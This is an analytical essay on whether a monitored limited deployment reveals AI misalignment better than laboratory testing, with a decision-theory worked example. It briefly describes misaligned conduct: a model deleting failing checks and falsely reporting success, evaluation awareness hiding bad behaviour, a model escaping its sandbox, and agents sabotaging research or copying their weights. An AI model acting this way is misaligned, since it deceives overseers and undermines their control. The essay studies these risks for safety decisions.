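# When Limited Real-World Deployment Reveals More About AI Misalignment Than Laboratory Evaluation

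## The choice between more testing, a small deployment and waiting

Companies that build large AI models test each new model before release by asking it questions, setting it tasks on a computer and trying to provoke it into behaving badly. A developer may still be unsure whether a model that passes is misaligned, because the tests cover only situations that somebody thought to build. A misaligned model tends to act against what its developers or users intend. A developer with this doubt has three options. It can keep testing. It can let a small group use the model for real work, while watching closely and remaining able to end the deployment. Or it can hold the model back until researchers have better ways to tell a misaligned model from an aligned one.

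Each option has drawbacks. Further tests take time, and the model may pass them for the same bad reason it passed the earlier ones. A small deployment exposes people and computers to a model that may be misaligned. Waiting gives up whatever good the model would have done and still carries some risk, because thieves can steal an unused model from a company's servers, as the evaluation organisation METR pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes a similar problem for governments, which it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Unlike a government, the developer can produce some of the missing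 evidence itself and decide how much to risk in getting it.

### Misalignment and the laboratory

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. This distinguishes misalignment from lack of ability and from misuse. If a company asks a coding model to repair a program that fails its checks and the model cannot find the fault, it lacks ability. If the person asking is a fraudster who wants the program for fraud, the problem is misuse. If the model deletes the checks and reports that the program now passes, the problem is misalignment, because nobody wanted it to do that. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also separates misuse from misalignment, and includes among misaligned acts those that have unintended consequences for the user and those that undermine human control. Tests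 of ability do not establish whether a model is misaligned because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, a demonstration that a system can complete a task tells us little about when it will attempt it.

Laboratory evaluation covers any test on situations that evaluators chose or built before deployment. The simplest form is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which every model is scored. The scores are useful for comparing models until most models score near the top, after which the benchmark barely distinguishes them. In red-teaming, people or other models act as adversaries and look for inputs that cause bad behaviour. Unlike a benchmark, red-teamers can adapt to the model they are testing. Bengio and colleagues caution that the findings depend on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model has, and that a team that finds nothing has not shown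 the risk to be low.

A third form is the automated audit. One model invents a scenario, plays the user and often the surrounding computer system, and gives the model under test openings to misbehave. A grader model then scores the transcript. This makes large numbers of tests practical. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document in which a developer publishes its test results), Anthropic reported tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts.

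### The rungs of a limited deployment

A limited deployment, or pilot, is real use by a restricted group, with monitoring and the ability to stop. Developers usually expand access in stages. Their own staff use the model first, then invited partners do, often under an agreement about what they may do with it. Before general release, the developer may also send a small share of ordinary traffic, say one request in a hundred, to the new model while the old model handles the rest.

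Before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave access only to a small testing group for 24 hours. Specialists ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel, and research leadership reviewed the findings before opening the model to the company's internal coding tools. Anthropic had allowed staff to use earlier models as soon as the evaluations run during training looked satisfactory. OpenAI mentions deploying models in constrained environments, releasing them only to trusted users, and, when a model is too risky to release at all, releasing only tools that the model developed.

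The stages of deployment are ordered by how many people the model reaches, which is a poor guide to danger. Staff are a small group, but the model they use may work close to the developer's research code, its safeguards and the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the model, which are all anyone needs to copy it). METR lists what a misaligned agent could attempt from there, including sabotaging AI research and copying its weights to hardware outside the company. A test run after staff have started using the model can't prevent either from happening before the test. Staff use therefore already counts as deployment, and a developer that treats it as an extension of the laboratory has skipped the decision about whether to deploy.

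### How real use differs from a test

Evaluators build tests around failures they already have in mind, while users bring whatever they happen to be doing. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes a way of replaying past conversations with an unreleased model, notes that traditional tests may not cover every kind of bad behaviour and that evaluators select for contexts in which trouble has occurred before. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Those were failures of reliability more than of intent, so they show that tests can miss problems because real use involves a different mix of situations, but not how often tests miss misalignment for that reason.

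A pilot, too, supports claims only about the conditions it covers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses the example of automated driving, where engineers evaluate a vehicle for particular roads, weather and traffic, and a claim about any other conditions needs further evidence. Similarly, a pilot among a developer's own engineers shows how the model behaves when engineers use it. Anthropic ran into this limitation in its 24-hour window, when restricting access to a few people also reduced the variety of settings in which the model was used.

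Many tests also end after a few exchanges, whereas an AI agent doing real work may run for hours or days. The full sequence of steps it takes on a task, called its trajectory, can go wrong even if each step looks acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues this from the case of a model that misbehaved in ways no existing test had covered, which led the company to pause staff access to it. Long trajectories are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Anthropic reports that an auditing model struggles to keep up a convincing pretence over a very long transcript, and since many of the worst behaviours are rare, evaluators would need a great many such transcripts.

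Another factor is the model's affordances, meaning what it can do in its setting given its tools, permissions, network access, memory and running time. A model that would misuse a password cannot do so in a test that gives it no access to one, so the test will record good behaviour. Benchmarks may leave out the tools, users and permissions that determine what happens in other settings, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, and a safeguard may go into service before anyone has tested it under the permissions of real use.

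The last difference is what situation the model believes it is in. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, correct or mistaken, that it is in a test. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently when it does not. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work at the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If the task itself looks like a test and users set the same task in real life, the model will be just as suspicious there, so the test is still a fair sample of its behaviour. Cues that exist only in the laboratory make the test less representative. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this measure but adds that a lack of such remarks is no evidence that awareness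 is absent. A monitored pilot reduces the difference but does not remove it, because a model may also work out that it is in a pilot.

### What only the laboratory offers

Evaluators can set up the situation in which a misaligned model would have most to gain, instead of waiting for it to arise. OpenAI concedes this advantage even while arguing for realistic data, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. The chance of seeing it is about one in ten. Constructed scenarios are often the only practical way to look for rare and severe failures.

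Testers can also repeat a scenario a thousand times, changing one detail each time, to find which detail triggers the behaviour. In deployment, each situation occurs once, with its own user and history. Even a careful reconstruction of a real incident may not reproduce the behaviour. When OpenAI replayed cases of misbehaviour to check new safeguards, the model did not always try the same thing again, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction.

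In the laboratory, researchers can also read and alter the patterns of activity inside the model's network. One of the checks in Anthropic's 24-hour window was an automated audit of the model with its evaluation awareness suppressed, which few developers would try while a model was doing a customer's work. Readings of a model's internal activity need careful interpretation because, according to Bengio and colleagues, techniques for explaining a model's inner workings depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when used improperly.

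The remaining advantage of laboratory testing is containment. Evaluators can restrict a model to a sandbox, a closed environment with little or no means of affecting the outside world, so failures normally don't harm anyone, as they might in a pilot. Sandboxes are not perfect, and a model at OpenAI got past its sandbox during an internal evaluation in 2026.

### Two positions

One position, advocated most persistently by OpenAI, is that limited use is part of safety work. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it would deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from running them, because it thought a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly all mental work) was better than a sudden one. It later argued that if capability grows continuously, the lessons from each system carry over to the next. By July 2026 it was arguing more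 specifically that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It therefore pairs testing with limited access, monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. It turns failures in the pilot into new tests, and widens access only after improving the model and its safeguards.

The other position is that a developer should screen a dangerous model before it touches any real system. METR asks, as a minimum, for tests of dangerous capabilities before widespread staff use. A stricter version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an essay in MIRI's single-author series, accepts that people learn from experiments but denies that this obliges anyone to run one that might kill everyone. It argues that whoever builds the system must show that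 it will not. Fortune (2025) reported a related complaint from Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, that the company's framing favours release unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Screening has weaknesses too, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024), writing from within MIRI, acknowledge in *Declare and Justify*. Evaluations assume that evaluators have thought of every threat, that the test task is a good proxy for the real one, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. Because many such assumptions cannot currently be justified well, Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to state and defend them.

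The two camps agree on a good deal. OpenAI calls testing before deployment essential, and METR calls it insufficient and wants better monitoring of internal use. The camps disagree about what to do when a model has passed its tests but nobody knows how much that shows about its safety. The first camp sees this uncertainty as a reason to try a small deployment and observe the model, while the second thinks the developer has not yet shown that the model is safe enough to deploy.

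### Prior and likelihood ratio

How much a pass is worth is a question that probability theory can at least make precise. Take a buyer looking at a used car of a type in which one in five has a failing gearbox. That one in five is the prior: the probability before any new evidence. In odds it is 1 to 4. The buyer drives round the block and hears nothing wrong. Suppose that a car with the fault stays quiet on such a drive 90 times in 100, and a sound car 98 times. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, about 0.92. Bayes' rule, in odds form, combines the two:

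posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a fault fall from 0.25 to about 0.23, which means the probability falls from 20 per cent to 19. The buyer has learned almost nothing from the drive, because a faulty car would probably have been quiet too. Suppose instead that the seller lends the car for a week of hills and motorways. A faulty gearbox would stay quiet all week 20 times in 100, and a sound one 98 times in 100. A quiet week therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2 and lowers the probability of a fault to 5 per cent.

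A bad result can be much stronger evidence than a good result from the same test. If 10 in 100 faulty cars and 2 in 100 sound ones would make a grinding noise on the short drive, the ratio is 5, and hearing the noise raises the probability of a fault to 56 per cent. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of hacking ability that is also lopsided. If a model cannot exploit a program even after evaluators point it to the flawed lines, it is unlikely to manage without help, whereas success with that much help is only a weak sign of danger. A flagrant breach in an easy test is strong evidence of misalignment, but a clean record is only weak evidence of alignment. Evaluation awareness weakens the clean record further, just as a seller who thickens the gearbox oil before each viewing makes faulty cars as quiet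 as sound ones. The ratio then falls to 1, and the buyer learns nothing from the drive, however long it is.

Much of the dispute between the two camps concerns these quantities. OpenAI's case holds only if the pilot resembles the week's loan, with a likelihood ratio much further from 1 than another round of tests would give and any damage small enough to repair. The MIRI essay starts from a higher prior and a loss that nobody could repair, and on those assumptions even a very informative pilot is not worth the risk. The buyer can use Bayes' rule to update a suspicion after the week on the motorway, but whether to borrow the car at all also depends on what would break if the suspicion is right. A bad gearbox might leave the buyer needing a tow, but bad brakes could cause a crash, so a mechanic should check them before the car is driven.

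## What a small deployment is worth: a worked calculation

The car buyer's week on the motorway gives better evidence than the short drive but costs more, so to compare the two, the buyer has to value the evidence. In decision theory, that value depends on what the buyer would do differently after seeing the result. A buyer who will buy the car whatever happens may learn a lot about its gearbox, but the week is worth nothing as a guide to the purchase. Similarly, for a developer with a doubtful model, a test or a pilot has value only if at least one possible result would change what the developer does next.

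### How decision theory prices evidence

Raiffa and Schlaifer gave the method its standard form in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They start with a list of acts the decision maker could take, a list of possible states of the world with a probability for each, and a value for every pairing of act and state. For each result that an experiment not yet run might give, they find the act that would then be best. They average the values of those acts, weighting each result by its probability, and compare the average with the value of the best act available now.

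Two quantities come out of this. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning the truth before choosing:

EVPI = E[ max over a of u(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ u(a, θ) ]

Here a is an act, θ is the true state of the world, u is the value of taking that act in that state, and E is an average over everything still unknown. In the first term, the decision maker learns θ and then picks the best act. In the second, they choose before learning θ.

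Real experiments give a result z that is only a clue to θ. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from choosing after seeing z:

EVSI = E over z of [ max over a of E[ u(a, θ) given z ] ] − max over a of E[ u(a, θ) ]

If the same act is best after every possible z, the two terms are equal and the EVSI is zero. An experiment's net gain is its EVSI minus its expected cost. Knowing the truth is at least as useful as any experiment, so no experiment is worth more than the EVPI. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes the EVPI as the most anyone should spend on a survey or other investigation.

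According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Schlaifer measured the value of information in 1959 as an expected gain in money, and in 1961 he and Raiffa measured it as a gain in expected utility, which can also reflect dislike of risk. Howard defined it in 1967 as the most one should pay for the information. These definitions can rank two sources of evidence differently when the decision maker dislikes risk. They give the same ranking when utility is linear, meaning that a loss ten times as large counts ten times as much. The example below assumes linear utility.

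Linear utility can be measured in units other than money. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's example, a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug could use the number of patients cured to measure both the benefit of adopting it and the loss from running a trial. Patients who do worse in the trial then count against the value of the evidence. People harmed in a pilot count in the same way.

### One model and one decision

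Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a finished model to everyone. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. They keep the sums easy, and none is an estimate for a real model. Full release gains 100 if the model is sound and loses 1,000 if it is misaligned. Holding it back gives 0. (The option of waiting for evidence that arrives by itself is left out here.) If p is the probability that the model is misaligned, release is worth

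100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

which is positive as long as p is below 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent.

If the prior probability that the model is misaligned is 5 per cent, releasing at once is worth 95 − 50 = 45, so without more evidence the developer should release. A developer who knew the truth would release the model only if it was sound, which has an expected value of 95. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 95 − 45 = 50, and no test or pilot can be worth more than that.

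A laboratory test costs 1 and flags 40 per cent of misaligned models and 5 per cent of sound ones. If 10,000 developers each have one model to test, 500 of the models are misaligned and 9,500 are sound. The test flags 200 of the misaligned models and 475 of the sound ones. Nearly 30 per cent of these 675 models are misaligned, well over the limit of 9.1 per cent, so developers should hold all 675 back. Of the 9,325 models that pass, 300 are misaligned, or 3.2 per cent, so developers should release all 9,325. The 9,025 sound models released gain 902,500 and the 300 misaligned ones lose 300,000. That averages 60.25 per developer, against 45 for releasing at once, so the test adds 15.25, or 14.25 net of its cost.

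If a pilot replaces the test, catching 80 per cent of misaligned models with the same false-alarm rate, it misses only 100 of the 500. The average value rises to 80.25, so the pilot adds 35.25. It also brings larger losses than the test. The delay loses 2 whether or not the model is misaligned, and if it is, the pilot does harm of 50, even if someone notices the misalignment in time. At a prior of 5 per cent the expected harm is 2.5, so the total loss is 4.5 and the net gain is 30.75.

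Pilot harm is an unusual research cost because its size depends on the thing the developer is trying to find out. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's basic formula, the cost of an experiment can depend on the experiment and its result, and they note that only trivial changes are needed to make it depend on the true state as well.

The pilot is worth 16.5 more per developer than the test because it detects more misaligned models. Both raise the same number of false alarms, but the pilot catches 200 more misaligned models in every 10,000, and each catch saves 1,000. The extra detection is therefore worth 20 per developer, while the pilot costs 3.5 more than the test.

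### Raising the pilot harm

With a prior of 5 per cent, each extra unit of pilot harm raises the expected loss by 0.05. The pilot therefore beats the test until the harm reaches 380, more than a third of the loss from a full release. Between 380 and 665, the pilot is worse than the test but better than releasing the model with no further evidence. Beyond 665, it is worse than both.

If the pilot can cause the whole loss of 1,000, its net value is −16.75. That figure assumes the damage can happen again after release if the pilot fails to reveal the misalignment. For a disaster that can happen only once, the net value is −6.75, with 2 lost to the delay and 4.75 to sound models held back by mistake. The pilot would then give no protection, because a misaligned model would already have caused the full loss during the pilot.

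So the pilot's value depends on how much less damage it can do than a full release. For a staff pilot close to the model's weights, the possible harm may be nearer to the 1,000 than to the 50.

### Where the prior has to lie

A developer who is already nearly certain has little use for either kind of evidence. The cutoffs follow from Bayes' rule in odds form. The release limit of 1/11 corresponds to odds of 1 to 10. An alarm in the pilot has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16, so it can raise the odds to 1 to 10 only if they started at 1 to 160 or higher, a prior of about 0.6 per cent. Below that prior, release is the better choice even after an alarm. A clean pilot has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, so it can lower the odds to the limit only if the prior was at most about 32 per cent. Above that, the developer should hold the model back even after a clean pilot.

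The test has weaker likelihood ratios, 8 for an alarm and 0.63 for a pass, so it can change the decision only when the prior is between about 1.2 and 14 per cent.

Doctors face a similar decision when considering a diagnostic test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease between which the doctor should test. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, treat without testing. The approach accounts for the risks of the test itself, since a test can injure the patient. In the developer's case, including the costs of the pilot and the test narrows the range of priors for which each is worth running. That range is about 0.9 to 27 per cent for the pilot and about 1.5 to 13.5 per cent for the developer's test.

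Greater suspicion of misalignment can therefore make evidence less useful. At a prior of 30 per cent, releasing the model would lose 230 on average, so without further evidence the developer would hold it back. A pass in the laboratory lowers the probability of misalignment only to 21 per cent, still more than twice the limit. The developer would hold the model back whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing and the developer loses its fee of 1. A clean pilot lowers the probability to 8.3 per cent, just enough to justify release, so the pilot's information is worth 6.5. But the losses from delay and expected harm now total 17, leaving a net loss of 10.5. Holding the model back from the start is better than using either source of evidence alone, although perfect information would be worth 70.

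OpenAI and MIRI could therefore disagree about the pilot even if only their priors differed. With the same detection rates and harms, the pilot gains 30.75 at a prior of 5 per cent and loses 10.5 at a prior of 30 per cent.

### Testing first

A developer can use both the test and the pilot. It can run the test first, hold the model back if there is an alarm, and pilot it otherwise. Suppose for now that the two results are independent given whether the model is misaligned, so that the pilot catches 80 per cent of misaligned models whether or not the test missed them.

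Among the 10,000 developers with a prior of 5 per cent, 300 misaligned models and 9,025 sound ones pass the test and go on to a pilot. The pilot catches 240 of the 300, so 60 get through both, compared with 100 for a pilot alone. Pilot harm also falls because fewer misaligned models reach the pilot. But the developers pay for the test, and the pilot's false alarms hold back another 451 sound models. With a pilot harm of 50, testing first is worth 30.37 net, slightly less than the 30.75 for the pilot alone.

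Testing first becomes the better option once the pilot harm exceeds about 69. The table gives the net gain over releasing immediately, for a prior of 5 per cent.

| Pilot harm if misaligned | Test alone | Pilot alone | Test, then pilot after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.25 | 30.75 | 30.37 |
| 100 | 14.25 | 28.25 | 28.87 |
| 380 | 14.25 | 14.25 | 20.47 |
| 665 | 14.25 | 0 | 11.92 |
| 1,000 | 14.25 | −16.75 | 1.87 |

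A pilot with a harm of 500 would be a poor substitute for the test, but it is still worth adding after a pass, because the pass has cut the probability of misalignment from 5 to 3.2 per cent and so reduced the pilot's expected harm. The pilot stops being worth adding at a harm of about 587.

The order matters even more to a suspicious developer. At a prior of 30 per cent, with pilot harm back at 50, neither the test nor the pilot was worth running alone. Together they gain 15.5 net. A pass lowers the probability to 21 per cent, which is too high for a release but below the 27 per cent at which a pilot stops being worth running. The test is valuable because it can change the decision to run a pilot, even though it can't change the decision to release. The rule that evidence must be able to change a decision therefore has to include decisions about gathering further evidence.

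Mougan and colleagues recommend a similar order for laboratory tests, starting with cheap, unintrusive ones and moving to demanding ones when the early results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. An alarm is a good reason to run a more realistic laboratory test, since that normally does little harm. But a pilot exposes real people to the model, and in this example an alarm in the test is a reason not to run it. At a prior of 5 per cent, an alarm raises the probability of misalignment to nearly 30 per cent, and the pilot would then have an expected loss of about 9.

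### When the test and the pilot miss the same models

Independence is a strong assumption, because a misaligned model may behave well in both settings for the same reason, such as hiding its aims. Suppose the pilot still catches 80 per cent of misaligned models overall, including every model the test would have caught. Of the 300 misaligned models that pass the test, the pilot then catches 200, or two thirds. It misses the other 100, as it would have done without the test. Testing first is now worth 26.37 with a pilot harm of 50, and it beats the pilot alone only once the harm exceeds about 269. At a prior of 30 per cent, the combination goes from a gain of 15.5 to a loss of 8.5.

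Overlap among false alarms has the opposite effect. If the test and the pilot would flag the same sound models, the second round holds back no extra ones. If detections and false alarms both overlap completely, the test catches no additional misaligned models. Its only benefit is to keep some misaligned models out of the pilot, which justifies the test's fee once the pilot harm exceeds about 43.

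The signals could also complement each other, since tests and ordinary use cover different situations. If ordinary use exposes the misaligned models that pass the test, the pilot will catch more than 80 per cent of them, and testing first will do better than the table suggests. The two overall detection rates are not enough to tell which case applies. To tell, we would need the pilot's detection rate among misaligned models that passed the test.

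In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) offers a framework to help organisations decide which AI projects to try. Under it, a developer may count a second check only if somebody measured it on attempts that had escaped the first, or if a representative test covered the two together. Multiplying two detection rates measured separately is not allowed. By that standard, the 80 per cent in the independent case would not count until someone had tried the pilot on models that passed the test, which is hard because few developers have a supply of misaligned models. But the pilot doesn't need to catch nearly that many. At a prior of 5 per cent and a pilot harm of 50, a pilot after a pass is worth running if it catches at least 26 per cent of the misaligned models that the test missed.

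### The same quantities in a framework for funding pilots

Srivastava writes about ordinary business software, and the risk in the examples is wrong payments more than misalignment, but the calculation has the same parts. Each decision in the framework concerns a use of AI at a given scope, meaning what the system may do, who checks it, how many cases it handles and with what limits. An organisation first decides what the system may do during a pilot, then whether the pilot is worth funding, and finally whether to expand. For the funding decision, the EVPI is the most that any pilot could be worth, and the EVSI is the estimated worth of the particular pilot.

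Three versions of a customer refund system illustrate the calculation. In the least autonomous version, the system recommends a refund and a person decides. A pilot would cost $80,000 and should yield information worth about $151,000 (the EVSI), so Srivastava recommends funding it. In the most autonomous version, the system pays refunds by itself up to a cap. A live pilot would cost $200,000, but even perfect information would be worth only about $89,000 (the EVPI), so the pilot would not be worth its cost.

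In the middle version, the system makes the payment after a person approves it. The pilot costs $140,000 and has the highest EVSI of all the candidates, about $335,000. Srivastava nevertheless advises against funding it as a route to approval at the proposed scale. At that scale, the system's risk rating would exceed the organisation's limit even if every required safeguard worked, so no pilot result could lead to expansion. The large EVSI was calculated for a decision that the organisation's own rules had already settled. A developer could make the same mistake by running a pilot whose results nobody has the authority to act on.

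For the self-paying version, the framework allows a shadow run, in which the system decides on real cases but nobody carries out its decisions. The run costs $15,000 and yields no information about financial benefit, so its EVSI for that benefit is zero. It could still show whether a live pilot is safe enough to start. The laboratory test at a prior of 30 per cent was useful for the same reason, though Srivastava does not quantify the benefit.

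The framework also exposes the worked example's assumption that the pilot and the full release are the same situation. The example relies on this when it treats a clean pilot as lowering the probability that the release will go wrong. Srivastava describes a refund system whose pilot could go well and whose expansion could still fail. The system handles 300 cases a day in its pilot and 1,644 after expansion. At the pilot's volume, the expected yearly loss without safeguards is $219,000, which is within the organisation's $300,000 limit. At full volume, safeguards must stop about 75 per cent of unsafe payments to stay within that limit, but the planned team of reviewers would stop only about 31 per cent.

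In the worked example, a large enough gain from a sound model can offset any amount of risk, because gains and losses go into one sum. Srivastava's framework keeps them separate and limits the expected loss. It rejects the safeguard design with the highest net value, about $2 million a year, because that design's expected loss is 11 per cent over the limit. Someone who thinks that a developer's profit should not offset harm to outsiders has reason to prefer this approach, though somebody still has to judge where to set the limit.

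Srivastava's figures are also synthetic. The accompanying software passes 279 tests, which confirm that it follows its own rules, but no one has tested whether those rules suit a real organisation.

### Inputs that nobody knows

One objection is that a developer cannot fill in the formula. Nobody has counted how many models out of 10,000 are misaligned, and a pilot's detection rate is disputed. Mougan and colleagues, writing about which tests a regulator may reasonably demand, say that determining how much information an evaluation provides and weighing that against its burden is an open challenge. They add that no single measure can capture the information, because one test may reveal more about one aspect of a risk and less about another. Choosing between tests, they say, therefore takes a value judgement as well as evidence.

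One reply is that a decision seldom needs the exact value of an input. It needs to know on which side of a break-even value the input falls. In one of Srivastava's designs, automatic checks stay within the loss limit if they catch at least 88.24 per cent of unsafe payments, so an organisation can ask whether its checks are better than that without knowing how much better. The worked example gives similar values when everything else stays as it was:

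- The pilot beats the test if it catches more than 47 per cent of misaligned models. The 80 per cent could be badly wrong without changing the choice.
- It also beats the test if its harm is below 380, more than seven times the figure in the example.
- It repays its own cost if the loss from releasing a misaligned model is anywhere between about 230 and 8,600.

The last range is wide, but some estimates fall outside it. If the loss is 10,000, the release limit drops to about 1 per cent. A clean pilot still leaves the probability of misalignment at 1.1 per cent, which is above the limit, so the developer should hold the model back whatever the pilot shows, and the pilot is worth nothing. For a loss on the scale feared in the MIRI essay, a pilot would be useful only if it had a much better detection rate and could not cause the same loss itself.

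Raiffa and Schlaifer answer the objection differently. They argue that people who refuse to write down their probabilities and values still act on some, and that the choice is then arbitrary. They criticize statisticians who treat the numbers 0.05 and 0.95 with superstitious awe. They don't claim that their method finds the best of all possible acts, and they would use it only for the parts of a decision where the decision maker thinks it worth the trouble. The method doesn't require a developer to value the whole company with and without the model, since only the differences between the acts matter.

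This is a fair defence of the calculation, but break-even values can make a result look more secure than it is, because each one assumes that every other input is right. Suppose the pilot catches 60 per cent of misaligned models instead of 80, raises false alarms on 10 per cent of sound ones instead of 5, and causes harm of 200 instead of 50. Any one of these changes alone leaves the pilot ahead of the test, but all three together cut its net gain to 8.5, below the test's 14.25. Such errors may well occur together, since a developer who monitors a pilot too loosely is likely both to miss misbehaviour and to let it do more damage.

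## Learning by acting compared with waiting for evidence

In the worked example, the developer could test the model, run a pilot, release it or hold it back, but the example left out waiting for evidence that would arrive without the developer acting. Suppose researchers elsewhere are working on a better way to detect misalignment and expect to have it in a year. Whether the developer should wait depends largely on whether it could reverse a release and whether the evidence it needs will arrive without a release.

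### Waiting when a release is irreversible

Economists first worked out the value of waiting in decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that a planner has a stronger reason to postpone irreversible development if they expect to learn more about its consequences. Henry developed the same idea that year. Economists call this extra value of waiting the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible, and the planner has a chance to learn.

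The worked example shows how large the quasi-option value can be. Suppose the developer cannot withdraw a model after release, and that in a year everyone will know for certain whether this one is misaligned. At the prior of 5 per cent, releasing now is still worth 45, plus the benefit of a year's head start, and waiting is worth 95. The developer should therefore wait unless the head start is worth more than 50. If it ignored the coming news, it would compare 45 now with 45 in a year and release at once for even a tiny head start. The quasi-option value is the 50 it overlooked. Here this equals the expected value of perfect information, because the news is perfect and free.

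In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defended the idea against Freeman, who thought the value could be negative. They argued that he had confused it with the net benefit of leaving the land alone, which can be negative. If the head start is worth 60, the developer should release now, even though the quasi-option value is still 50. Irreversibility is a reason to wait, but the benefits of acting may still outweigh it. Fisher and Hanemann also agreed with Freeman that analysts should not estimate quasi-option value separately and add it as a further benefit. A developer that has worked out what it would do after each possible piece of news has already included it.

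### When the evidence comes only from acting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anybody builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, the development itself generates the information, so the argument for waiting no longer holds. They credit this point to Freeman and, independently, to Miller and Lad's *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (1984). If only building produces information, a planner who waits a year faces the same choice with the same doubts. The chance to learn then strengthens the case for building some now, even if the building is irreversible.

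Oil drilling off California involves dependent learning, because a company finds out whether a structure holds enough oil by drilling exploratory wells. Fisher and Hanemann think such learning is unusual in the decisions to which economists have applied quasi-option value. For example, biologists can study whether the plants in a forest have medical uses without anyone taking the irreversible step of cutting the forest down, although somebody has to fund and organise the research.

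Robert Pindyck drew a similar distinction in 1993 for business projects of uncertain cost. A firm learns how hard a plant is to build only by building it, which is a reason to start, but it learns what materials will cost by watching the market, which is a reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) combines the two in a model of firms adopting AI for commercial gain. A firm can pay the full cost of deployment now, wait to see how good AI becomes, or pay less for a pilot to learn things specific to its organisation. After the pilot, it can still deploy or abandon the idea. The paper also cites earlier research warning that such a sequence counts as an option only if the downside is bounded and the firm still has a real decision to make.

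Some evidence about a possibly misaligned model can come from waiting, since methods for examining a model's internal activity improve whether or not anyone deploys it. Other evidence, such as how the model behaves over several days with a customer's files and permissions, is much harder to get without letting it do such work. Fisher and Hanemann say the practical conclusion depends on two empirical questions, whether the information comes only from development and how much development it takes. If one exploratory well is enough, the company has no reason to open the whole field to learn.

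### A machine that may break down

Bandit problems, named after slot machines, describe learning by acting. A gambler faces several machines and doesn't know how well each one pays. Every pull earns or loses money and reveals something about the machine. Playing the machine that looks best so far is called exploitation, and trying another to learn about it is called exploration. A pull with a poor expected return may still be worthwhile if what the gambler learns improves later choices.

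Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, studied a version in which any news that arrives is bad. A user chooses between a safe machine with a known running cost and a new one that is cheaper if sound but breaks down at random times if bad. Their example is the lithium-ion battery, which is lighter than nickel-cadmium. After suspected battery fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350.

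A pilot can work in the same way. Suppose a misaligned model causes visible incidents at an average rate of r per month, at random times, and a sound model causes none. The chance that a misaligned model stays quiet for t months is exp(−rt), whereas a sound model is certain to stay quiet. The likelihood ratio of a quiet period is therefore exp(−rt). If p is the prior, the probability of misalignment after t quiet months is

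p·exp(−rt) / (p·exp(−rt) + 1 − p)

With a prior of 10 per cent and r = 0.5, or one incident every two months on average, exp(−3) is about 0.05 after six months. If there have been no incidents by then, the probability of misalignment falls to about 0.005/0.905, or 0.55 per cent. At this incident rate, a pilot would take a little over three months to reach the worked example's detection rate of 80 per cent.

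A period without incidents is weaker evidence of alignment when r, the rate at which a misaligned model causes incidents, is low. If such a model causes an incident once every twenty months on average, six months without one lower the probability of misalignment only from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent. The formula counts only incidents that somebody sees, so if some failures stay hidden, r is lower than the rate at which failures occur.

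### When to start and when to stop

Keller and Rady show that if only bad machines break down, the best policy has a single cutoff. The user should start the risky machine only if the probability that it is bad is below the cutoff, and should return to the safe machine for good after the first breakdown. A period without breakdowns gives no reason to switch back, because it makes the user more confident that the risky machine is good.

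For a single user, the cutoff is

s(ρ + r) / (r(s + ρh))

where s is the monthly cost of staying with the safe machine, h the cost of a breakdown and ρ the monthly discount rate. Suppose a developer loses 10 a month by not using its new model, an incident costs 500, r is 0.5 and the discount rate is 1 per cent. Never trying the model costs 10 a month for ever, worth 1,000 today. Trying a misaligned model costs 500 for the incident and then the same 10 a month, about 1,470 in today's terms. Trying a sound one costs nothing. The trial is worth starting at any prior up to 1,000/1,470, or 68 per cent.

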